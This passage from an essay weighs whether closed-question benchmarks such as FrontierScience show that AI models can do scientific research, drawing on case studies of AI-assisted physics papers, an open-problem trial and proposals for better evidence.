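The finished paper took two weeks and includes a new factorisation theorem, a rule for splitting a difficult calculation into simpler parts. Schwartz reports that other physicists are using it. Duraisamy (2026) quotes his estimate that the project would have taken one to two years with a student or three to five months alone. By that estimate, he worked 6 to 11 times faster than he would have alone. This is weaker evidence than a timed comparison because it relies on one person's guess about how long the project would have taken.

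Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the nine models in the first FrontierScience results, where no model scored above 25% on the Research set. It still did most of the work on a publishable paper, but Schwartz corrected it through 110 drafts, whereas the benchmark gives a model one attempt without help. For a scientist who can check the work, how well a model responds to correction may matter more than how often it is right the first time.

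### Open problems

Ansari and colleagues, the Yale-led team, found the reverse, with high scores but no discoveries. Besides auditing the benchmarks, they gave several open problems in theoretical physics to GPT-based agents similar to those that had succeeded on open conjectures in mathematics. The agents made considerably less progress in physics and had not fully solved any of the problems by September 2026.

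Ansari and colleagues mention this trial only briefly, without naming the problems or saying how many there were, how long the agents worked or how far they got. If there were five problems and the agents had a 30% chance of solving each, they would still fail on all five 17% of the time. Physicists have worked on some open problems for decades without solving them, so an agent can fail to solve them and still be useful. The trial is still a good reason not to treat a score of 90% on closed questions as evidence that a model can do research by itself.

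Part of the difference between the fields may be how easily an agent can check its work. A program can often decide whether a mathematical proof is valid. In theoretical physics, as Schwartz points out, much of the work is choosing the right approximations, and a calculation can be correct even when its starting assumptions are wrong. Scherrer's integral and the gluon formula were closer to mathematics in how easily they could be checked. Ansari and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Brenner, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff that reports an AI-assisted solution to an open problem in theoretical physics, so at least some such problems are within reach.

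### Exams or discoveries

Some researchers consider hard closed questions a good measure of scientific ability. *SciAgent* (2025), a paper on a system of cooperating agents, treats olympiad performance as a core indicator because the problems are new each year and require several stages of modelling. The case studies partly support this view. Scherrer needed an integral and Guevara and colleagues needed a formula, and either problem could have been a benchmark question if someone had already known the answer. Closed questions are also easy to repeat.

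The opposing view is that only new, independently checked findings count. OpenAI comes close to this view in its announcement of FrontierScience, which calls the discoveries AI helps generate the most important benchmark and places FrontierScience "upstream of that". A model cannot have memorised a result that nobody knew, and it cannot earn rubric points for saying the expected things. But discoveries are a poor way to compare models because they are rare, people publicise the successes, and the credit is hard to divide when an expert has chosen the question and corrected the drafts. The independent check is often missing too. Spears, for example, judged his own simulation, and its printed code appears to contradict his explanation.

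If the questions and marking are sound, closed questions are enough to show that one model calculates better than another. They don't establish that AI can do science, so it seems reasonable to demand new findings as evidence for that claim. A public list of open problems would give better evidence than scattered success stories if scientists chose the problems in advance, recorded every attempt and hint, and had outsiders check the results.

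None of this shows how much a higher score helps a working scientist. Wang and colleagues, Brueckner and colleagues, and Ansari and colleagues do not correlate benchmark scores with research outcomes. A simple correlation across models would be hard to interpret. With ten models, it would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Even a strong correlation could arise because newer models score higher while scientists get better at using AI over time. A randomised trial would avoid this problem by assigning research groups to models with different scores and counting the results that pass outside checks. The trial would probably take a year or more, and most groups would want to switch to a newer model by then.
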